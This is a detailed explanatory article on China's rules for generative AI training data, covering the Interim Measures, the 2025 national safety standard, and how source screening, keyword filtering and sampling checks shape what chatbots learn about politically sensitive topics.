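# Political standards for training data in Chinese generative AI

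## How training data shapes a chatbot and who regulates it in China

In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow rules on both what their systems produce and the data used to train them. These systems include chatbots, image generators and others that produce text, pictures, audio or video on request. The main regulation, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023 and requires companies to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Technical standards under the regulation also require developers to exclude content that harms the national image, incites separatism or otherwise breaches "core socialist values", the official values the Communist Party promotes throughout public life.

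Training data means all the text, images, audio and video that a developer uses directly to train a model. A company can change what a chatbot tells people about politics through this data or by other means, such as a word filter. A user who sees a refusal usually cannot tell which one caused it, and can easily blame the data for something that a simple word filter did.

### Four points where political content can leave or enter

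Take the question of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, when Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters.

Before training starts, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and filters it. Keyword lists catch documents that contain particular terms, classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories) catch some of the documents that avoid those terms, and people check samples by hand. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), hereafter "the 2025 standard", requires developers to filter all their training data in ways like these. A web page about the massacre is an obvious target for these filters. If they caught every such page, the finished model would have no information about the massacre and could only dodge questions about it or invent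 answers. But filters miss some pages, and Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, consider it effectively impossible to exclude everything objectionable from this much data. They add that a model can make things up in any case.

Developers use the text that passes the filter for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text and acquires general knowledge. If the data contains many official accounts of 1989 and very few by witnesses, the model becomes more likely to complete a sentence about Tiananmen Square with the official account. This can happen without the developer deciding it should. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight and colleagues (2026) found news scripted or curated by the Chinese state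 in datasets that developers use to train language models.

A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of chosen examples that show how to follow instructions and which requests to refuse. These examples can also teach it to give a particular answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied both behaviours in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download and run without the company's app. Asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 skipped the written reasoning it normally produces and replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it again skipped the reasoning and gave a paragraph of official language on reunification. Naseh and colleagues gathered about 10,000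 English prompts that triggered one of these two reactions. Of these, 97.3 percent drew the ready-made favourable answer and 2.7 percent drew an outright refusal, so counting only refusals would miss most of these responses.

No outside software filtered what passed between the user and the downloaded copy, so the refusal must come from the model itself. Naseh and colleagues attribute it to choices in training or alignment but cannot say exactly which. Fine-tuning is the more likely source, because a model seems unlikely to learn a stock apology in an assistant's voice from web pages.

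A company can also leave the model unchanged and use separate software to censor its answers, which is called output blocking. This explains an incident that Fortune (2025) described in January 2025. When a user asked DeepSeek's own app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out information on the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." The deleted text must have drawn on either the training data or a web search, so filtering the training data had evidently not put the event out of the system's reach, and fine-tuning had not reliably suppressed it.

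The same kind of software can block a question before the model answers. In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's servers. Four of the five (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi) blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at the input stage when it was asked in Chinese. The models never began an answer, so their training data had no effect on what the user saw. The recordings also show that a service can display something different from what its model wrote. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's servers sent back an unremarkable answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content.

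Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a block in the provider's own service affects only that service, whereas a restriction in the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is present in every copy of the model. Filtering, pre-training and fine-tuning all affect the weights. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, a study of Chinese models, found that developers who built on these models struggled to remove the political guidance in them.

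### The regulators and the ranking of their rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet regulator, and the law firm White & Case also describes it as the lead regulator for generative AI. It shares the job with the six other bodies that signed the Interim Measures with it, including the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the state broadcasting regulator.

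The CAC's oversight includes training data. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on a nationwide campaign, relays the CAC's statement that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of "training and output content". The statement included no details of what the companies had changed.

China has no single AI law. Work on a comprehensive one has stalled, according to the business news outlet Caixin Global (2025), and the legislature instead added an article on AI to an existing statute. AI is therefore governed by several layers of rules.

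Statutes passed by the national legislature rank highest. The most relevant are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legal scholar Ge Chen calls the foundation of the system in his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). They say little directly about the politics of training data. The new AI article in the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to building up training data resources and monitoring risks more closely, but does not specify what the data should or should not include.

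Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next, followed by departmental rules, issued by ministries and agencies. English-language summaries tend to confuse the two. White & Case, for example, calls the Interim Measures an "administrative regulation", but they appear to be a departmental rule because the CAC and its partner agencies issued them, not the State Council. The legal database China Justice Observer classifies an earlier set of CAC rules on online content as a departmental rule.

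National standards are at the bottom and contain most of the detail. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity, is in charge of those for generative AI. The 2025 standard is numbered GB/T 45654-2025, in which GB stands for *guobiao*, "national standard", and T for *tuijian*, "recommended". The Cybersecurity Law obliges companies to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, but a recommended standard is not legally binding by itself.

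A company could ignore the 2025 standard on paper, but in practice it would have trouble launching a chatbot. Services able to influence public opinion must first register with the CAC and pass a safety assessment, a process officially called filing, and the standard's introduction lists support for filing among its purposes. It is harder to establish how strictly officials enforce each clause. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, considers it unclear whether the more stringent measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

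Some of those companies helped to write the standard. Its listed drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, along with universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This fits a long-standing arrangement that Liu and colleagues describe, in which the state sets the political boundaries and private companies turn them into working rules for their own products. It may also be why the standard relies so heavily on keyword lists and spot checks, which Chinese internet companies used long before they had chatbots.

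### Which services the rules cover

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, which excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. This includes chatbot apps and interfaces that let other companies' software call the model. The measures also cover foreign companies, and if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. Separate state provisions may also apply to the use of generative AI in news, publishing and film-making.

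The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies as long as they develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A bank that runs a model only for its own staff is exempt, as is a laboratory that trains one for an experiment. Both must still comply with the statutes above.

The exemption probably has less effect than it seems. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer will want to put it to many uses. If one of those is a public chatbot in China, the developer has good reason to prepare the training data with the rules in mind from the start. The resulting filtering and fine-tuning then affect everyone who uses the model, including an engineer in Berlin who downloads the weights and is not subject to the Interim Measures.

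### Core socialist values and the older lists of banned content

The Communist Party set out the core socialist values at its Eighteenth National Congress in November 2012. There are twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for the individual. They have since spread through Chinese legislation. The Cybersecurity Law requires the state to promote them online, and the Interim Measures require every public AI service to uphold them.

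It would be hard to screen a dataset for insufficient harmony or friendliness, and the 2025 standard does not attempt it. There the values serve as the heading for eight kinds of banned content, and most of those eight are much older than the chatbots. In 2000 the State Council issued rules for websites, available in English from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, with nine kinds of content that nobody could publish or pass on. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019) cite those rules as part of their legal basis and extend the list to eleven. Side by side, the family resemblance is plain:

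| Subject | State Council rules, 2000 | CAC rules, 2019 | 2025 standard, values heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| State power | Subverting state power | Subverting state power | Inciting subversion of state power |
| National standing | Harming the state's dignity or interests | Harming the state's honour or interests | Harming the national image |
| Ethnic relations | Inciting ethnic hatred | Inciting ethnic hatred | Promoting ethnic hatred |
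| Terrorism | No separate entry | Promoting terrorism or extremism | Promoting terrorism or extremism |
| Falsehood | Spreading rumours | Spreading rumours | Spreading false and harmful information |
| Religion | Heretical teachings, superstition | Heretical teachings, superstition | No separate entry |

"Dignity" and "honour" in the second row are two translators' versions of the same Chinese word, *rongyu*. The Interim Measures changed the word to "image" in 2023. The drafters otherwise trimmed and updated the earlier text and, like their predecessors, ended with a catch-all for anything else that laws and regulations prohibit.

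The standards also inherited the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information", which they use for material that must stay out of training data. The 2019 rules already separate illegal content, which nobody may publish, from "adverse" content, which publishers should prevent and resist. ("Adverse" and "unhealthy" translate the same Chinese word.) In 2019 the milder category included misleading headlines, celebrity gossip and tasteless remarks about disasters. In the 2025 standard the whole phrase refers mainly to 29 listed risks, some of which, such as copyright infringement and the leaking of trade secrets, are unrelated to gossip or politics.

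The older rules were for people and companies that post things online. An article of the Interim Measures applies them to chatbots by giving providers the legal responsibility of a "producer" of online content. Whatever a chatbot writes therefore counts as the company's own publication and is subject to the same prohibitions as a blog post. This responsibility covers only the model's output. The rules of 2000 and 2019 do not mention training data, and the technical standards extended their list of prohibitions to the text a model learns from.

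## What the Chinese rules mean by truth, accuracy and objectivity

The duty to improve training data comes from a single line in Article 7(4) of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, which requires providers to increase the data's *zhenshixing* (真实性), *zhunquexing* (准确性), *keguanxing* (客观性) and *duoyangxing* (多样性). The last three translate easily as accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The first is harder to translate because *zhenshi* can describe a statement that is true or a thing that is genuine. Translators have chosen "truth", "veracity" and "authenticity". The choice matters because a genuine newspaper article can be full of errors.

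The Interim Measures define three terms, but none of the four qualities. The technical standards give a little guidance. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a companion to the 2025 standard, requires developers to assess the *zhenshixing* of their data but sets no criteria. An assessor only checks design documents and logs for evidence that the developer did so. The clause directly follows one on poisoned data (examples that an attacker plants to damage a model), which suggests that the drafters meant genuineness. But developers must also check fine-tuning data for "wrong knowledge" (错误知识), which plainly concerns truth.

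The rules explain objectivity the least. Under the 2025 standard, a company's instructions to its annotators, the people who label or write examples for training, must cover all four qualities in a way that suits the field. Assessors check that the instructions deal with objectivity, so in effect each company writes its own definition. The test for diversity is mostly a count of sources. Each language and each medium needs more than one. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, so ten provincial party newspapers on ten domains would count as ten sources.

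### From a guarantee to an effort

The first version of the rule was stricter. The draft that the CAC put out for comment in April 2023, translated by DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), required training data to "be able to ensure" the four qualities. The Chinese verb, *baozheng* (保证), means "to guarantee". Under a literal reading, a provider would have broken the rule by training on anything untrue, however careful it had been. A training set large enough for a chatbot contains novels, advertisements, forum arguments and out-of-date science, so it is hard to see how any developer could have complied.

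In July the CAC and its partner agencies replaced the guarantee with a duty to take "effective measures" (采取有效措施). The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to "core values of socialism"* described the change as a move away from lofty goals that companies had to meet in every case. Cai (2023) compared the two versions for the law firm Zhong Lun in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* and judged the final obligations more restrained. The rules do not define "effective", but regulators can require a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, so the provider needs evidence to show them.

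The drafters did not loosen everything, though. The changes to Article 4, which contains the general duties, went in both directions:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Data must be able to guarantee the four qualities | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
| Accuracy of outputs | Outputs must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
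| Falsehood in outputs | Ban on false information | Ban on "false harmful information" |
| National image | No mention | Ban on content that harms it |
| Social order | Ban on content that may disturb economic or social order | Ban on undermining social stability |
| Morality | Social morality, public order and good customs | Social morality and ethics |
| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

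The phrase in the third row is a literal translation of the Chinese (虚假有害信息), which has no "and" or "or" between the two adjectives. China Law Translate's version of the Chinese central government's text has "fake and harmful information", while the version in the LexisNexis database of Chinese central government rules has "false or harmful information". If "or" is right, an accurate statement could break the rule by being harmful. "And" seems more natural, since the drafters added "harmful" to a ban that already covered everything false.

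### Where the political rules are

Article 7(4) contains no political test and does not mention the Party, the nation's image or core socialist values. Three other items in Article 7 deal with lawful sources, intellectual property and consent for personal information. The last item, Article 7(5), obliges providers to follow other laws and the requirements of the relevant regulators. The CAC can use it to impose political requirements on data without writing them into the measures.

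The political list in Article 4(1) applies to what a service generates. The Chinese text uses *bude shengcheng* (不得生成), "must not generate". The LexisNexis translation keeps the verb "generate", but China Law Translate's omits it, so a reader could easily mistake the list for a ban on any handling of such content, including training.

The measures include harming the nation's image on that list but do not define it. Ge Chen, in his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, finds an earlier ban on damaging the national image in the deepfake rules that took effect in January 2023. The April draft of the measures left the phrase out, and the final text in July added it. The surrounding text gives some idea of its meaning. Article 4(1) places it next to endangering national security and interests. The 2025 standard puts it in the same entry as those two and lists false and harmful information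 separately, further down. An accurate statement can therefore harm the national image under these rules.

Before launch, developers must test the model on questions it should not refuse, and the required topics include China's image, political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model therefore has to be able to discuss the country's image without harming it, and can't simply avoid the subject. On martyrs, Chen cites a court decision against a blog post that questioned the official account of how five soldiers died in the Second World War, which suggests how little room for discussion there can be.

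The first sentence of Article 4 requires people who provide or use generative AI services to respect social morality. It does not mention training data and, again, does not define the term. According to Chen, the authorities interpret "social morality" broadly, which gives officials wide discretion. He also describes how they use decency rules against sexual material that doubles as political satire, so a morality clause can reach political speech, at least in borderline cases.

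Article 4(2) requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and so on at several stages, including "the selection of training data". The drafters did not add those words to the political list in Article 4(1).

The 2025 standard extended the ban from output to training data two years later. Its Appendix A lists the main safety risks of "training data and generated content" together, and the first group repeats the political list from Article 4(1) almost word for word. So the ban on training data that harms the country's image comes from a recommended standard, and the regulation itself bans only the output.

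### Common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception

The 2025 standard covers accuracy in more detail for a model's answers than for its training data. Developers must use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors. Assessors check that the company's documents require accuracy and that some technical measures exist, but they do not have to measure how often the model is right. They do test sampled answers against a pass mark for political and other safety risks.

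The standard's two tests of accuracy, scientific knowledge and mainstream belief, usually agree. They would conflict if a clinical trial found a popular herbal remedy useless while most people still believed in it. The main text of the standard joins the tests with "and", so a good answer would have to meet both, which is impossible in this case. Appendix A joins them with "or", so content counts as inaccurate if it is grossly inconsistent with either one. On a literal reading, a medical chatbot's answer would be inaccurate whether it recommended the remedy or called it useless. The chatbot could not decline to answer either, because the standard permits refusals only for questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out banned content.

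On a medical question, an assessor would probably side with the clinical trial, and the word "grossly" allows some deviation. But the standard does not rank science above common belief, so a cautious company might give an answer that mentions both without choosing between them.

Political questions are harder to judge because there is often no common scientific knowledge to appeal to, which leaves only mainstream perception. The standard does not specify whether this means the perception of specialists, the Chinese public or the official media. Where the state controls the news, the version of an event that most people have heard is usually the official one. The test would then tend to favour official accounts, even if its drafters were thinking only of chatbots making scientific errors.

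The test has limited direct effect. Its entry in Appendix A is for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. It is also not among the 29 risks that make training data "illegal and unhealthy", so a developer need not remove a document merely because it contradicts the mainstream view. The test can still affect training indirectly, because developers' filtering classifiers and safety annotation instructions are supposed to cover all 31 risks in the appendix, including this one. Safety annotation produces the examples that teach a model to give safer answers.

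### A true report that embarrasses the state

Chen recounts that local authorities in Wuhan detained several bloggers in early 2020 for warning about an outbreak of a SARS-like virus. He also cites the letter of reprimand that the Wuhan police gave to Li Wenliang, a doctor who had told people about the outbreak. A developer today might find, among billions of web pages, an accurate news report from those weeks about the virus and the detentions.

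Article 7(4) is a reason to keep the report. The report is both true and genuine, so it satisfies either meaning of *zhenshixing*. It is also accurate, and it adds diversity in the everyday sense because it contains something that the official statements of the time lacked. Article 4(1) does not apply yet, because no model has generated anything.

When the report reaches the filter, two entries in Appendix A could exclude it. "False and harmful information" should not cover a true report, although a reviewer in January 2020 could have cited a police reprimand as proof that it was false. "Harming the national image" is the bigger problem because it can apply even to accurate reports. If the reviewer decides that the report makes China look bad enough, it counts as illegal and unhealthy information and must be removed.

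Deleting the page does not breach Article 7(4), because the duty to take effective measures applies to the training data as a whole and does not require keeping any particular page. So whenever one rule favors keeping a page and the other favors deleting it, the developer can satisfy both only by deleting it.

If the filter misses the report, the model may repeat what it learned from it when a user asks how Wuhan handled the outbreak. Article 4(1) does apply to that answer. If the answer counts as illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the regulators, even though the same sentence was good training data under Article 7.

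### Two readings of the same words

Chen reads the Interim Measures as a system of ideological exclusion. He says developers must ensure their data meets ideological, ethical and technical standards, and he lists "authenticity" alongside alignment with core socialist values. In practice, he argues, they must leave out politically sensitive material from the outset. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) builds on Chen's chapter and ties his argument to the wording of Article 7(4), presenting truth, accuracy and objectivity as part of a set of strict ideological standards for training data.

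The text supports this reading, though mostly outside Article 7(4). Chen's footnotes for the passage cite Article 4. The duty to uphold core socialist values comes at the start of Article 4(1), before the words "must not generate", so it can be read as covering everything a provider does. Article 7(5) lets regulators add requirements for data. Chen also argues that officials enforce the rules on falsehood selectively, acting quickly against "disinformation" from government critics and often tolerating rumours that support the official position. If the same officials judge whether training data is true, the word "true" will probably take on a political meaning, whatever the drafters intended. The purpose of the technical standard also supports this reading. Georgetown's translators, in a note to the 2024 draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation, describe the standard's main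 aim as stopping AI systems from generating content that the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

On the other reading, Article 7(4) is an ordinary rule about data quality, and a separate rule covers censorship. The clause opens with a duty to raise "the quality of training data", and any machine-learning engineer would recognise the four goals that follow. The best evidence comes from the annotation rules in the 2025 standard, which would be odd if "accurate" already meant "politically acceptable". "Functional" annotation teaches a model to perform tasks, and its instructions must lead to data with the four qualities of Article 7(4). "Safety" annotation has separate instructions, which cover the political risks. If a spot check of functional annotation finds inaccurate content, the company redoes the batch, but if it finds illegal and unhealthy information,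 the company has to discard the batch.

The companion standard also puts its truth assessment and its limit on illegal and unhealthy information in separate clauses. For the fine-tuning stage that shapes a model's values, developers must choose data that fits "human values or ethics" (人类价值观或伦理道德). The requirement does not mention socialist values.

The drafting history also fits this reading. Between April and July 2023, the drafters relaxed the data quality duty in Article 7(4) and added national image to the list of banned outputs. If they had meant Article 7(4) to keep politics out of the data, they would probably not have weakened it while expanding the political bans on outputs.

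Chinese commentary addresses the question indirectly. Cai's remark about restraint concerns how heavy the obligations are. Lin (2025) examines the supply of training data in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and finds it too small, too scattered and too low in quality. Lin lists regulation among the causes and recommends being lenient about what goes in and strict about what comes out (*kuanjin yanchu*, 宽进严出). That recommendation would make little sense if quality meant political conformity, because stricter control of the data would then improve its quality.

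The second reading is the better account of Article 7(4). The first is closer to what developers experience, because they have to satisfy both the clause and the standards, and the standards do require political exclusion. But Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama go too far in finding that requirement in the words "truth", "accuracy" and "objectivity". The distinction matters because Chinese regulators could adopt Lin's proposal and stop filtering training data for national image without changing Article 7(4).

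### A values test for companion chatbots

Regulators have since written a political test for training data into binding rules, though for a narrower group of services. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft in December 2025 with its *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The draft covered "human-like" AI, meaning chatbots that imitate a personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers were to use datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody "fine traditional Chinese culture" (中华优秀传统文化).

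The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the draft put values into the data pipeline rather than relying only on filtering outputs. Xin (2026), a media scholar at Fudan University, compares Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and also sees building values into AI design as typical of the Chinese approach.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called compliance a major challenge. A company can check for conformity with core socialist values by searching for banned content, as in the 2025 standard, but the draft also required traditional culture to be present in the data. Language models learn from many texts, such as railway timetables and programming manuals, that don't violate socialist values but don't embody traditional culture either.

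The CAC and four other bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the rules into Japanese as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 11, which covers training data, no longer mentions traditional culture but still refers to core socialist values. It requires data to come from lawful sources and comply with laws, administrative regulations and the requirements of those values.

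The final text also has a narrower scope. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, among other services, if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. An ordinary general-purpose chatbot therefore probably falls outside the rules, unless its provider also offers it as a companion.

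The final text is tougher in other respects. The draft's list of banned outputs covered harm to national security, honour and interests, harm to ethnic unity, illegal religious activity and rumours. The final list adds subversion, separatism, terrorism, anything contrary to core socialist values, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Providers must now cover their handling of training data as a separate item in their safety assessments. The final text also adds fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan where people's lives or health suffer. In 2023, by contrast, the drafters removed the fines from the Interim Measures.

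Article 11 is also relevant to the dispute over Article 7(4). It contains a values test and, in separate items, duties to improve the transparency, reliability and diversity of the data. It does not mention truth, accuracy or objectivity, although companion services must still follow the Interim Measures, which the new rules supplement. When the drafters wanted a political test for training data, they stated it explicitly rather than relying on "truth" or "objectivity" to imply it.

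The values test must allow a companion model to encounter some forbidden material. The same article requires providers to make outputs safer by methods such as negative sampling, which uses examples of what a model should not produce, and adversarial training, which exposes it to inputs designed to make it fail. Both methods need bad examples, which a developer would not have after removing every text that conflicts with core socialist values.

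## Screening sources and filtering records under the national standards

The Interim Measures require companies to improve their training data but don't specify how, so the 2025 standard sets out a procedure. A developer tests each source, such as a website or a dataset, and rejects those with too much banned content. It then filters every document from the accepted sources and samples the result to check that enough of it is clean. Each step uses a list of banned content at the back of the standard.

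### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard lists 31 "main safety risks" in five groups. The opening group covers content that violates core socialist values and has eight entries:

- inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
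- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

The next risks are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations (including copyright infringement), and seven violations of individual rights (such as defamation and invasion of privacy). Together with the eight before them, they make up the 29 risks classed as illegal and unhealthy information. The remaining two risks, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in high-risk services, don't count against a source or a document.

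Most of the political entries describe what a text does, such as inciting subversion or promoting extremism. A court report about a man convicted of inciting separatism does neither, so a careful reader would keep it. But the report shares many words with a separatist leaflet, so a keyword list would match both.

The copyright entry raises a different problem, because almost every article on the web belongs to somebody. If a reviewer counted each unlicensed article as an infringement, hardly any commercial website could stay under a 5 percent limit. Whether training on an article infringes copyright is also a legal question that nobody can settle page by page. Companies therefore probably count mainly political, sexual and discriminatory material when they test a source. The keyword rules support this inference, since a company's keyword list has to cover only the 17 risks in the first two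 groups.

### Testing a source before and after collection

Before collecting from a source, the developer examines a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal and unhealthy, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data it obtained and must not train on any source that exceeds 5 percent. The second test presumably exists because websites change and a crawler can bring back a different mix of pages than the developer expected. Developers may sample by hand, with keywords or with a classifier.

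A news site with 100,000 articles would fail if 6,000 of them, or 6 percent, contained listed content. The developer would then lose the other 94,000 articles too, including sports results and weather reports. An online encyclopedia with a million entries would pass if 20,000 of them, or 2 percent, contained listed content, even though that is more than three times as many as on the news site. The developer would lose only the entries that the filter catches later.

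The rule therefore most affects sources that specialise in politics. A human rights organisation or an overseas Chinese newspaper is much more likely to exceed 5 percent than a general reference site, even if the reference site has more banned pages in total.

The result of the source test depends on what counts as one source, and an entire open dataset can count as one. Suppose the same 100,000 news articles arrive inside an open dataset of 50 million web pages. The 6,000 banned articles then make up only 0.012 percent of the source, so the news site would pass the test as part of the dataset, and the filter could keep its harmless articles. The standard prevents this for datasets that contain only links, because a developer who follows the links must treat the pages as data it collected itself. No such rule applies to datasets that contain the text.

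The standard also omits the size of the sample. In 100 items from a source where 4 percent of the content is on the list, a developer should expect to find four. By chance it will sometimes find six or more, which puts the sample over the limit. A larger sample makes such accidents rarer:

| True share of listed content | 100 items sampled | 1,000 items sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (should pass) | Fails 21 percent of the time | Fails 5 percent of the time |
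| 6 percent (should fail) | Passes 44 percent of the time | Passes 10 percent of the time |

The acceptable source, at 4 percent, fails a single test about one time in five when the developer samples 100 items and about one time in twenty when it samples 1,000. A source has to pass two tests. If the developer samples 100 items for each, the source at 4 percent has a 38 percent chance of failing at least one, and the source at 6 percent has a 19 percent chance of passing both.

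Assessors are unlikely to correct such mistakes. They read at least 10 percent of the developer's test records, checking the share of banned content in each and what the developer did when that share exceeded 5 percent. The method doesn't require them to sample the source again. The standard also doesn't define what the 5 percent is a percentage of. If a long article contains one offending paragraph, a developer could count the whole article or only the paragraph.

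### Mixing domestic and foreign sources

Developers who need foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so a Chinese-language newspaper from Taiwan is foreign and the English edition of a Beijing newspaper is domestic.

The standard sets no ratio of domestic to foreign data. Assessors check each batch of training data and accept either a reasonable mixture of the two or no foreign data. A developer can therefore train entirely on domestic sources, as long as there are several for each language and medium, but can't train entirely on foreign ones. Because assessors judge the mixture across the whole batch, Chinese web pages could balance a large collection of English scientific papers.

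Requiring domestic text in every mixed batch has a political effect, even if the rule's drafters only wanted variety. Text on mainland websites has usually been subject to censorship before developers collect it, so the rule guarantees that every mixed batch includes text written or edited under those controls.

### Filtering with keywords and classifiers

Every document must be filtered before training, even if its source has passed the screening test. The standard does not prescribe a filtering method but gives guidance on keyword libraries and classifiers.

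The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so each company can decide how to distribute the other 7,500. The standard doesn't supply any of the terms. Companies should update the library at least weekly, which makes sense because people keep inventing new spellings and code words to get past censors. The updates help filter the next dataset, but they can't remove anything from a model that has already been trained.

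A classifier that has learned to distinguish news reports from propaganda can keep a document even if it contains a suspicious word. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for classifiers.

Accuracy matters a great deal when most documents are harmless. Imagine a million documents, of which 2 percent contain listed content. A developer uses a filter that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. (The error rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a task this vague.)

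| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed content | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| Total | 47,400 | 952,600 | 1,000,000 |

The filter removes 47,400 documents, 62 percent of them harmless. It removes only a small share of all harmless documents, but there are 49 of these for every banned one, so the mistaken removals outnumber the correct ones.

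The mistakes are also likely to be concentrated in politically sensitive subjects. A filter for incitement to separatism may well flag a history essay on Tibet or a police statement about a terrorist attack. The model then learns less about the whole subject, sometimes including the government's own account of it.

The standard's tests of a finished model cap how often it may refuse harmless questions, but nothing in the standard limits how many harmless documents a filter may delete. A company nervous about registration can make its filter stricter without failing any data test, and the only drawback is that it loses more data.

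The same errors can distort the source test if the developer uses the filter as its sampling tool. In the encyclopedia, where 2 percent of entries contain listed content, the filter would flag about 4.7 percent of all entries, most of them wrongly, and the encyclopedia would barely pass. Because of these false alarms, any source with a true share above about 2.3 percent would tend to fail, even though the limit is 5 percent.

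### Checking what remains

After filtering, the developer or an outside assessor checks the data in two ways. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least 10 percent of each type, and at least 98 percent must be clean. The standard calls the clean share the "qualified rate".

A sample of 4,000 gives a fairly precise result. A dataset with 5 percent listed content would almost certainly fail the manual check, and one with 3 percent would almost certainly pass. But 96 percent is a lenient pass mark for ordinary web text. In the example above, reviewers would find about eight bad documents in the sample, and the limit is 160. The original million documents were 98 percent clean and would have passed without any filtering. In a dataset of a billion documents, 40 million could contain listed content without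 breaching the limit.

The manual check is especially weak on rare political subjects. If one document in 100,000 discusses the 1989 massacre, a random sample of 4,000 would include no such documents about 96 percent of the time. A developer could keep all of them and still pass, because the qualified rate combines all the risks and so depends mainly on common problems such as pornography. Whether those documents are removed depends on the company's keywords and classifiers, which the manual check hardly tests. The questions put to the finished model before launch give developers a stronger reason to care about such topics.

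The machine check covers far more data, but it can miss the same banned documents that the filter missed. The standard describes classifiers as tools for filtering training data, and it allows the same kind of keywords and classifiers in the check. It does not require the checker to use a different set. If the developer runs its filter again on the 952,600 documents that the filter kept, it will flag none of them, because it has already removed everything it recognises as banned. The qualified rate will be 100 percent, even though 2,000 banned documents remain.

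Running the filter again can reveal a batch that somebody forgot to filter, or documents that match keywords from the latest weekly update. But a developer needs people or a separately built tool to find material that the filter can't detect.

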